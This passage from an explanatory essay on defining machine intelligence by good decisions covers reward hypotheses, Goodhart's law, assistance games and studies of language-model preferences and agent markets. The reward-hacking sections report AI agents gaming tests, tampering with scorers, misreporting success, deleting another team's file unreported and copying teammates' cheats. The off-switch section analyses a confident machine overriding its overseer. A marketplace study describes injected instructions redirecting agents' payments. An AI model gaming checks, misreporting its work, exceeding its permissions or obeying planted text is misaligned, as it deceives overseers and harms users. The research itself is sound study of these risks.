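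Covering every environment doesn't solve the other two problems either. In the survey, AIXI would settle on some estimate between 42% and 82%, but the choice of reference machine could affect that estimate permanently. An agent with no credible prior also wouldn't know whether to minimise regret or plan for the worst, even if it knew that the truth was on the list. Legg and Hutter's approach therefore answers the objection that no formal setting could include the real world, but it doesn't give an agent good grounds for its probabilities.

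### Evidence from tasks that are hard to score

If machines could not be intelligent in large worlds, they should make little progress on tasks whose terms nobody can fix in advance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take humans. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

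Models do less well where success is hard to define. Newsroom America describes two METR tests of judgement. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is likely because developers train models by rewarding success, which is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

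These results fit the view that machines do best in small worlds. They fit Landgrebe and Smith's stronger thesis less well, because models also seem to be improving on tasks that are hard to score. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) reports rapid progress in every area he examined, including areas people consider uncheckable, and argues that critics mistake AI being worse at a task for AI not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and expects training methods to keep working on them, but more slowly. Even if his forecast is too optimistic, a closing gap is poor evidence of a permanent barrier.

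It is less clear how quickly the gap is closing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google collected on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is closer to a large world than a benchmark is, because it involves unclear instructions and unexpected obstacles. The comparison shows how far benchmarks can overstate present ability in such work, but it doesn't show that the ability can't grow.

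A task can also be hard to score without belonging to a large world. Judges may know every relevant fact about a philosophical argument and still disagree about how good it is, which is a problem with the objective. Conversely, next year's oil price depends on events that nobody can list, but anyone can later check a forecast of it. METR's judgement tasks therefore give only indirect evidence about whether machines can cope with settings that nobody specified.

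It would be better to test machines on forecasts of new events, or on work in places that change after training ends, provided that people face the same changes. Landgrebe and Smith propose a similar test, and predict that machines will fail on data that testers keep out of training and continually renew. Repeated success at a human level would be strong evidence against their view. Repeated failures despite better training and much more computing power would support it, though no finite number of them could prove that every future machine will fail.

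Such a test can't measurably cover a large world. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, in *AI: Where We Are, Where Are We Going?* (2023), argues that testers of self-driving cars need to measure how well their scenarios cover the situations that matter on real roads. They could list all of those situations only if the world were small. In a large world, they can only keep adding situations that neither the machine's designers nor its human rivals had prepared for.

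Dominitz and Manski's claim about machines is easier to test. Researchers could give models and econometricians the same surveys with missing answers, ask for the narrowest range each could defend, and later compare those ranges with the true answers from official records. The better group would give narrow ranges that still usually contained the truth. This would show which group makes more credible assumptions, but not which rule an agent should use to choose within a range.

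## Can a goal be stated as a quantity to maximise?

Even a complete description of a setting does not determine which decisions are good. The delivery robot's designer had to assign values to a delivery, a fall and a detour, and the best route depended on those values. A definition based on good decisions needs such numbers for every task, so it matters whether numbers can express every goal and whether people can find the right ones.

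### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup added that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. For example, a squirrel that maximises its survival time has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social life, because each of these helps it survive.

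They also argue that a single number can represent any goal, since it can combine several aims with weights. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums miss some sensible compromises. For example, a hospital robot on a night shift might score 10 for speed and 0 for quiet if it hurries, 0 and 10 if it creeps, and 4 and 4 if it moves at a moderate pace. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate pace is always worth 4, and the better of the other two is worth at least 5. No weighting therefore selects the moderate pace, though a hospital that wants neither score to be terrible would choose it.

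A single number can express this preference if the robot's reward is the lower of its two scores for the night. The robot then has to keep both running totals, because its reward depends on the whole night rather than on any single step. So the example counts against weighted sums more than against single numbers. Vamplew and colleagues make a better practical point about changing priorities. If the hospital starts to care more about quiet, a robot that has learned about speed and quiet separately can adjust almost at once, while one that has learned only from the combined number has to learn again.

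### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, and among gambles that lead to different histories. They ask when a Markov reward can express it, meaning a reward that depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. The discount factor may vary from step to step. They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

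- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is not allowed.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
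- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount factor, whichever two histories they are.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already uses completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, which together give every whole history a utility. A designer could turn that utility into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility after each step, but the payment might then depend on everything that had happened before. Temporal indifference removes this dependence. If $t\cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$, then

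$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

As in the Bellman equation, the value is the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

People can reasonably reject several of these conditions. Some goods, such as justice and mercy, may not be comparable, and Abel and colleagues point out in their critique of the field's dogmas that a reward function cannot represent this. Continuity rules out absolute priorities, such as a policy that no number of prompt deliveries could justify any extra risk to a patient. Few hospitals hold that policy, though, since putting any robot in a corridor adds some risk.

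A limit on falls, like the 4% limit for the delivery robot, violates independence. Always taking the short route would lead to a fall on 10% of trips, so the hospital prefers the long one. But if the robot takes the long route on 60% of its trips anyway, the hospital would rather it took the short route on the other 40%, because that mix just meets the limit and earns more.

Temporal indifference is the least familiar condition. If a coin toss decides whether a hospital robot delivers emergency blood or clean towels, and the discount factor is 1, the condition requires the hospital not to care which of the two deliveries a minute's wait at the lift would delay. A real hospital would care a great deal. The designer can usually fix this by including the cargo in the robot's observations, so that waiting with blood and waiting with towels count as different steps.

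Skalse and Abate draw a harsher conclusion from similar mathematics in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They prove that Markov rewards can't express certain goals that involve several objectives, an aversion to risk, or what could happen rather than what does. An example of the last is "always stay where you could get back to the depot". A designer who knows the building can write a reward that penalises every place with no way back, but a designer who doesn't know it can't. Bowling and colleagues would answer that such preferences break one of their assumptions or conditions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether preferences that break them count as goals, as they clearly do in ordinary speech.

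### Doing the same thing twice

The simplest failure needs only two states and two actions. On every trip the robot passes junction A and then junction B, and can keep left or right at each. To avoid confusing people, the hospital wants it to do the same thing at both, and doesn't mind which. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the rewards at the two junctions, and ignore discounting. The four policies are then worth

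$$LL=r_A(L)+r_B(L),\quad RR=r_A(R)+r_B(R),\quad LR=r_A(L)+r_B(R),\quad RL=r_A(R)+r_B(L).$$

The same four rewards appear in $LL+RR$ and in $LR+RL$, so the two sums are equal. But if both consistent policies were better than both inconsistent ones, $LL+RR$ would have to be larger. Therefore no choice of rewards can express the hospital's wish, and discounting the reward at B doesn't change that.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved this for the opposite task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable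 policies differed more from one another.

The hospital's task violates temporal indifference, which requires that putting the same step in front of two histories never reverses the preference between them. The robot should prefer left at B if it went left at A, and right at B if it went right. The designer can fix this by including what the robot did at A in its state at B, then rewarding it for making the same choice at B. The example therefore shows only that a reward can fail to express the goal under a given description of the state. Still, the designer has to know in advance what the robot should remember, and a reward that depended on the entire history would be very hard to learn from.

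A designer who wants one particular policy can always express that goal as a reward to maximise. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, the reward can be +1 for each action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. But the designer must then already know what to do in each situation, and the agent only has to copy the answer. A reward is useful to a theory of intelligence when it describes what to achieve and leaves the agent to work out how.

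### Goals with more structure

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank all policies the same way. Researchers can then compare ways of writing goals by what they can express and how easy they are to plan with. Constraints, attitudes to risk and temporal logic can express things that a Markov reward can't, and a planner can still work through them one step at a time. Strict priorities also express more, but in Abel and Ho's comparison they don't allow this step-by-step planning.

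Other work relaxes the conditions. Many learning programs receive an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varying their actions at random, which seems to conflict with independence. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that the bonus follows from the axioms if independence covers only chance events in the environment and not the agent's own random choices. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which a person's preferences can depend on the whole history and a planner can still work backwards from the end. One condition is that the person always agrees with their future self.

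Transitivity is reasonable for one person but can fail for a group. For example, three nurses might rank three delivery styles in ways that make the group's preferences intransitive. This matters because developers of language models often learn a reward from many people's choices between pairs of answers.

| Nurse | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | quiet | cautious |
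| 2 | quiet | cautious | fast |
| 3 | cautious | fast | quiet |

Two of the three nurses prefer fast to quiet, two prefer quiet to cautious, and two prefer cautious to fast. The usual method would convert each two-to-one majority into a reward difference of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Going from fast to quiet to cautious and back to fast, these differences add up to 2.08, but for any three real numbers they must add up to zero, so no reward can match all three. The best-fitting reward rates all three styles equally, although each nurse has a definite ranking.

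Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle of this kind to show that a more detailed reward model isn't always better. A more detailed model can tell more answers apart, but it also exposes more cycles that no single number can fit. In their experiments, which included three real sets of preferences, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

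### Goodhart's law

Even when numbers can express a goal, people may choose the wrong ones. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who trains for a marathon by rewarding herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If she doesn't also penalise herself for slowing down, she can collect the most reward by alternating slow and fast days indefinitely.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem with monetary targets in 1975. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The following example uses invented figures to show how this might affect the delivery robot if the hospital rewards it for each completed trip but wants parcels to arrive intact.

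| Trips per day (measured score) | Share of parcels intact | Intact parcels per day (true value) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 30 | 90% | 27 |
| 40 | 75% | 30 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 60 | 25% | 15 |

Up to 40 trips, whatever raises the score also raises the true value. Beyond that, the robot raises its score by rushing and breaking things. Dong and colleagues cite work by Leo Gao and others, who found in 2023 that the score from a learned reward model and the true reward diverge along smooth curves as optimisation gets stronger.

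Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined it in 2022. Under their definition, a measured reward is unhackable if no change of policy that raises it can lower the true reward. They proved that if the agent can use any policy, including random mixtures, a measured reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

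The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Two rewards with different weights increase in different directions, so some small change in the agent's behaviour raises one and lowers the other. This makes perfect safety from hacking almost unattainable, but it doesn't imply that the loss will be large or that an agent will find it. Skalse and colleagues also showed that useful unhackable rewards exist if the agent has only a finite list of policies. A hospital that capped the robot at 40 trips a day would be relying on this exception.

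The robot that makes 60 trips is an awkward case for the definition of intelligence. It makes the best decisions by the stated objective but the worst by the hospital's real one. Under a definition that refers only to the stated objective, it is the most intelligent robot in the table. That is defensible, since a person can also be clever at gaming a target, but the score then measures ability at a task that nobody wanted done.

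### How often AI agents cheat

Tests of AI agents show the same gap between score and value. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 leading models 23 hacking challenges and checked every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the challenge without cheating only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they cheated in ways such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some instructions made four of the models cheat more.

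The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on similar tasks in July 2026, with 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

The latest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models on this test and gives the share of each model's runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines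 it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise, and they suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. The small differences mean less. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a low average can hide a scenario in which the model always cheats. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they would call the same behaviour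 cheating.

These rates come from ordinary tasks that Gray Swan designed, so they aren't estimates of how often agents cheat at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with these rates, because it covers a different behaviour and counts only severe cases.

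Agents may also behave much worse in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A hospital that chose its robots by how often each cheated alone could therefore end up with a team that cheats far more often than those rates suggest.

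### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective at all, even though better tests and training can remove particular errors in one. He compares the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also cites Norbert Wiener, who had seen a program learn to play draughts better than its author. Wiener warned in 1960 that people must be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want.

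In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes an alternative: a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others had formalised this idea in 2016 as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine can therefore earn more by asking questions, watching what people do and accepting correction.

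Their best-known example, from 2017, concerns an off switch. Suppose the delivery robot finds a trolley blocking a corridor. Moving it is worth +10 if it is just in the way (probability 0.6) and −10 if a nurse left it there for an emergency (probability 0.4). The robot can move the trolley, do nothing, or announce its plan and let a nurse who knows the facts stop the robot.

| Choice | If moving it is good (0.6) | If moving it is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
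|---|---|---|---|
| Move the trolley | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the nurse | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the nurse blocks only the harmful cases. If $U$ is the value of the action, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The left side is the value of deferring to someone who knows $U$, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working, even without a rule about off switches. This reason comes entirely from its uncertainty. A robot that was certain the move was good would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by deferring. If deferring caused a delay that reduced the value by more than 4, the uncertain robot would do better to act.

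### Mistaken people and mistaken machines

Real people aren't perfectly informed. Let $q$ be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let $e$ be the probability that the nurse makes the wrong call in either case. Acting is worth $20q-10$ and deferring is worth $10q-10e$, so deferring beats acting only when

$$e<1-q.$$

The robot should defer to the nurse only if she is wrong less often than the robot expects its own plan to be. With $q=0.6$, she can be wrong up to 40% of the time. With $q=0.99$, she has to be wrong less than 1% of the time. A robot that learns a lot about what people want will therefore gradually stop deferring to them, which is right if its confidence is justified.

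The robot may not defer when it should. Suppose a faulty model of the hospital makes it 99% sure that moving the trolley is right, when the true probability is 60%. If the nurse errs 5% of the time, the robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from deferring. It therefore moves the trolley and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have averaged 5.5. Ryan Carey raised this objection in 2018, showing that errors in the machine's assumptions can remove its reason to obey. This is a serious problem for a safety measure, because the machine overrides people when it is confidently wrong.

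The machine also needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose to please a child. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, and that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve this. The designer has to add assumptions about people, and these may be wrong.

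Russell's proposal extends the definition of AI as good decision-making more than it abandons it. The unknown objective becomes another hidden fact about the environment, like a wet floor that a robot can't see, and the machine maximises its expected utility given what it has observed. The designer has to specify a prior over possible objectives and a model of human behaviour instead of a complete objective. This is still a specification, but some of its errors are easier to correct, because evidence can lead the machine away from a wrong guess about the objective as long as its prior gave the right objective some probability.

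The change makes the machine's decisions harder to grade, because a tester has to know what people really prefer, which nobody could write down in the first place. The proposal is also limited in the same way as the reward hypothesis, because the machine is uncertain only about which utility function is correct. If the hospital's wishes are the combined preferences of the three nurses, no utility function matches them, so the robot can't find one no matter how many questions it asks.

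## What present AI systems show about the definition

A utility function can describe an agent's choices if and only if those choices meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model's choices fit expected utility theory without knowing its utility function. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, so consistent preferences about the world in general would be a side effect.

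### Consistency tests

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which outcome it preferred, and the researchers also asked with the order swapped. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$ that made the following formula fit the answers as closely as possible:

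$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

The left side is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ is one unit better than $y$ and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

One test counts cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave their own highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

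The results on delay fit the standard theory less well. GPT-4o discounted money hyperbolically, meaning that the first months of a delay reduced the money's value much more than later months did. Suppose a delay of $t$ months divides value by $1+t$. An agent then prefers 10 now to 15 next month, which is worth only 7.5 to it. It also prefers 15 in 13 months to 10 in 12 months, but after 12 months have passed it will prefer the 10. A fixed discount factor never causes such a reversal.

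Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, if a model prefers a treaty that ends most of the fighting in a region to some other outcome, it should also prefer a treaty that ends all of the fighting to that outcome. Ajayi et al. built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. For each pairing of a ladder with an alternative, a model passes if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

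The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. In the GPT-5.4 family, the pass rate didn't rise steadily with model size, but letting the models reason before answering helped at every size.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it (70.7%) than without it (79.5%).

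The test is very strict, since one extra loss in 20 at any step fails a model. Most curves rose overall, and a smooth rising curve fitted them well. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that chooses the ladder's outcome every time at all seven steps passes without being sensitive to the differences. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate (80.1%) but unusually flat curves. The failures are unlikely to be just noise, because they cluster by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from.

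### Preferences that models act on

Both of those studies asked for opinions about hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles. On a set of questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and cycling was −0.67.

Part of this trend comes from position bias, the tendency to pick whichever option comes first (or second). When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions. On a set of professional tasks it fell to −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring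 how a model behaves, but a test for stable underlying preferences should present the options in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

The preferences themselves are more surprising. Given a short and a long version of the same job, models chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. They nearly always preferred questions that invited the sort of essay they write when free to write anything, and 84% of those essays were contemplative. Developers have no obvious reason to want these preferences. If such a model could choose its own tasks in a hospital, it might leave tedious but important ones, such as updating medicine records, until last.

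Consistent choices also don't show that a model works towards what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared entries for outcomes the model ranked high with entries for outcomes it ranked low.

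| What differed between the two entries | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since their work improved when they were urged to try harder, and they didn't ignore the sponsor, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. They may not have believed the promise, or training may have taught them to do a task equally well whoever benefits. An expected-utility maximiser that believed the promise and could win by trying harder would have tried harder for the outcome it preferred. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking in one kind of test is poor evidence about motives elsewhere.

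### Numbers, gambles and probabilities

It is easier for a model to rank options consistently than to give consistent amounts. If a model estimates that someone would pay 30 for one item and 20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers. This matters for software that uses a model to estimate what a user wants and then maximises the resulting utility function.

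*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B took gambles almost exactly when their expected value exceeded the sure amount. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one when the two had the same expected value. A person with a single prior would have no general reason for this preference, though Binmore's upper and lower probabilities allow it. When prompted to act with mild fear, the model never gambled.

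*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports that models largely met the axioms tested, except independence of irrelevant alternatives. This axiom requires that adding an option never changes the ranking of the others. Minimax regret violated it in the hospital example, when the hospital opened its tunnel.

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a more systematic test in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), using theorems that give exact conditions under which a finite set of answers fits some objective. For example, suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. Someone can sell it a bet on each outcome that pays 1 if correct, collect 1.10, and pay out only 1 whatever the weather. The guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit staked measures the inconsistency and can be calculated without knowing whether it rains.

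Passing such a test can still mean little. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of consistency in budget choices, but the experiment offered only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews also stresses that a perfectly consistent model could have terrible beliefs and a terrible objective. The tests therefore measure one precondition for decisions to be good by some standard, but don't show whether they are good by anyone else's.

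### Games between language models

When several agents interact, even perfect consistency doesn't determine the right choice. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, 2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many two-player games for a fixed number of rounds. The models did well in games that rewarded self-interest, such as versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that required coordination. GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once.

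GPT-4 had trouble coordinating in a game where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. For example, two robots might get 10 and 7 if both keep left, 7 and 10 if both keep right, and nothing if they block each other. If they alternate between left and right together, each averages 8.5. GPT-4 failed to adapt to a partner that simply alternated, but it did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. At least part of its difficulty was therefore in using what it could predict to choose a move.

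Those models are now old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several providers and generations and finds the pattern in its title. Game theory would predict this. Many competitive games have one clearly best policy, so better reasoning pushes all players towards it. Cooperative games often have several equilibria, and a model's training can determine which one it aims for.

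### A market run by agents

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace tests decisions in a setting closer to ordinary commerce. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with a language model acting for each. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and facilities, received offers and paid for one. The customer's utility was

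$$U=V\times F-P,$$

where $P$ is the price and $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. $V$ is the value of having the need met, set at twice the average price. If a meal costs 10 on average, buying a suitable one for 9 is worth 11. Buying one for 8 at a restaurant without the requested parking is worth −8.

The researchers could calculate the best possible total because they had written every menu and every request. When the search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that total. When agents had to write their own queries and sort through the results, the leading models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored facilities.

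Agents did worse when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. More options can never lower an ideal agent's expected utility, because it can ignore the extra ones. A limited agent has to read them first, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that poor matches filled up the agents' memory and led to weak early offers.

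Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time. Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing. It is harmless if all the offers are equally good, and sensible if waiting has drawbacks. But it costs the customer money when a better offer is about to arrive, and it gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to improve their food. An agent that chooses well from a fixed list of offers could therefore help make the offers in a market worse.

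Some agents were also easy to manipulate. Businesses could put fake awards in their descriptions, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the businesses that planted false instructions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the same model could make nearly optimal or poor choices depending on how the market presented its options.

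### Why general agents must contain a world model

Brooks thought a robot could do without a description of the world if it kept sensing its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit to this idea in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its policy how its environment behaves.

The environment in the theorem is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the ward and then returning to the depot, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

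In the proof, an observer infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a hospital lift arrives full 10% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this only by watching a robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left and then find the lift full at most $k$ times in 100 calls, or turn right and then find it full more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence the lift, so a competent robot picks the likelier result. With $k=9$ it turns right, because "more than 9" has a 55% chance. With $k=10$ it turns left, because "at most 10" has a 58% chance. The observer can infer from the switch at 10 out of 100 that the probability is about 10%.

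Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.1$, $\delta=0.1$ and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.045. The error shrinks as the agent can handle longer goals, even if it often fails. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability being estimated. If the lift breaks down once in 1,000 calls, an estimate from the same agent's policy might be anywhere from zero to nearly six in 1,000.

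The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy gives no useful limit on these probabilities.

Their proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although an agent that randomises must have $\delta$ below one half. It also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original statement required.

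This result supports defining intelligence by decisions. It shows that agents this general can't decide well without containing a model of the world, which critics often treat as something extra that a system could lack while deciding well. But "contain" here means only that someone can extract the probabilities from the agent's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses them to plan. Block's lookup table would contain a world model in this sense too, if it listed the right action for every goal and history. The theorem also starts from a given list of states, so it doesn't address Dreyfus's question of how an agent picks out what matters. And it describes an agent that is already competent, however long it took to become so.

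### Learning from a few examples

Chollet's definition concerns that last point, the speed of learning. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule, which the system has to work out and apply to a new grid. In December 2024 ARC Prize verified a score of about 88% on the first version for a preview of OpenAI's o3, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later it verified 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle, a nearly 390-fold drop in cost for a similar score.

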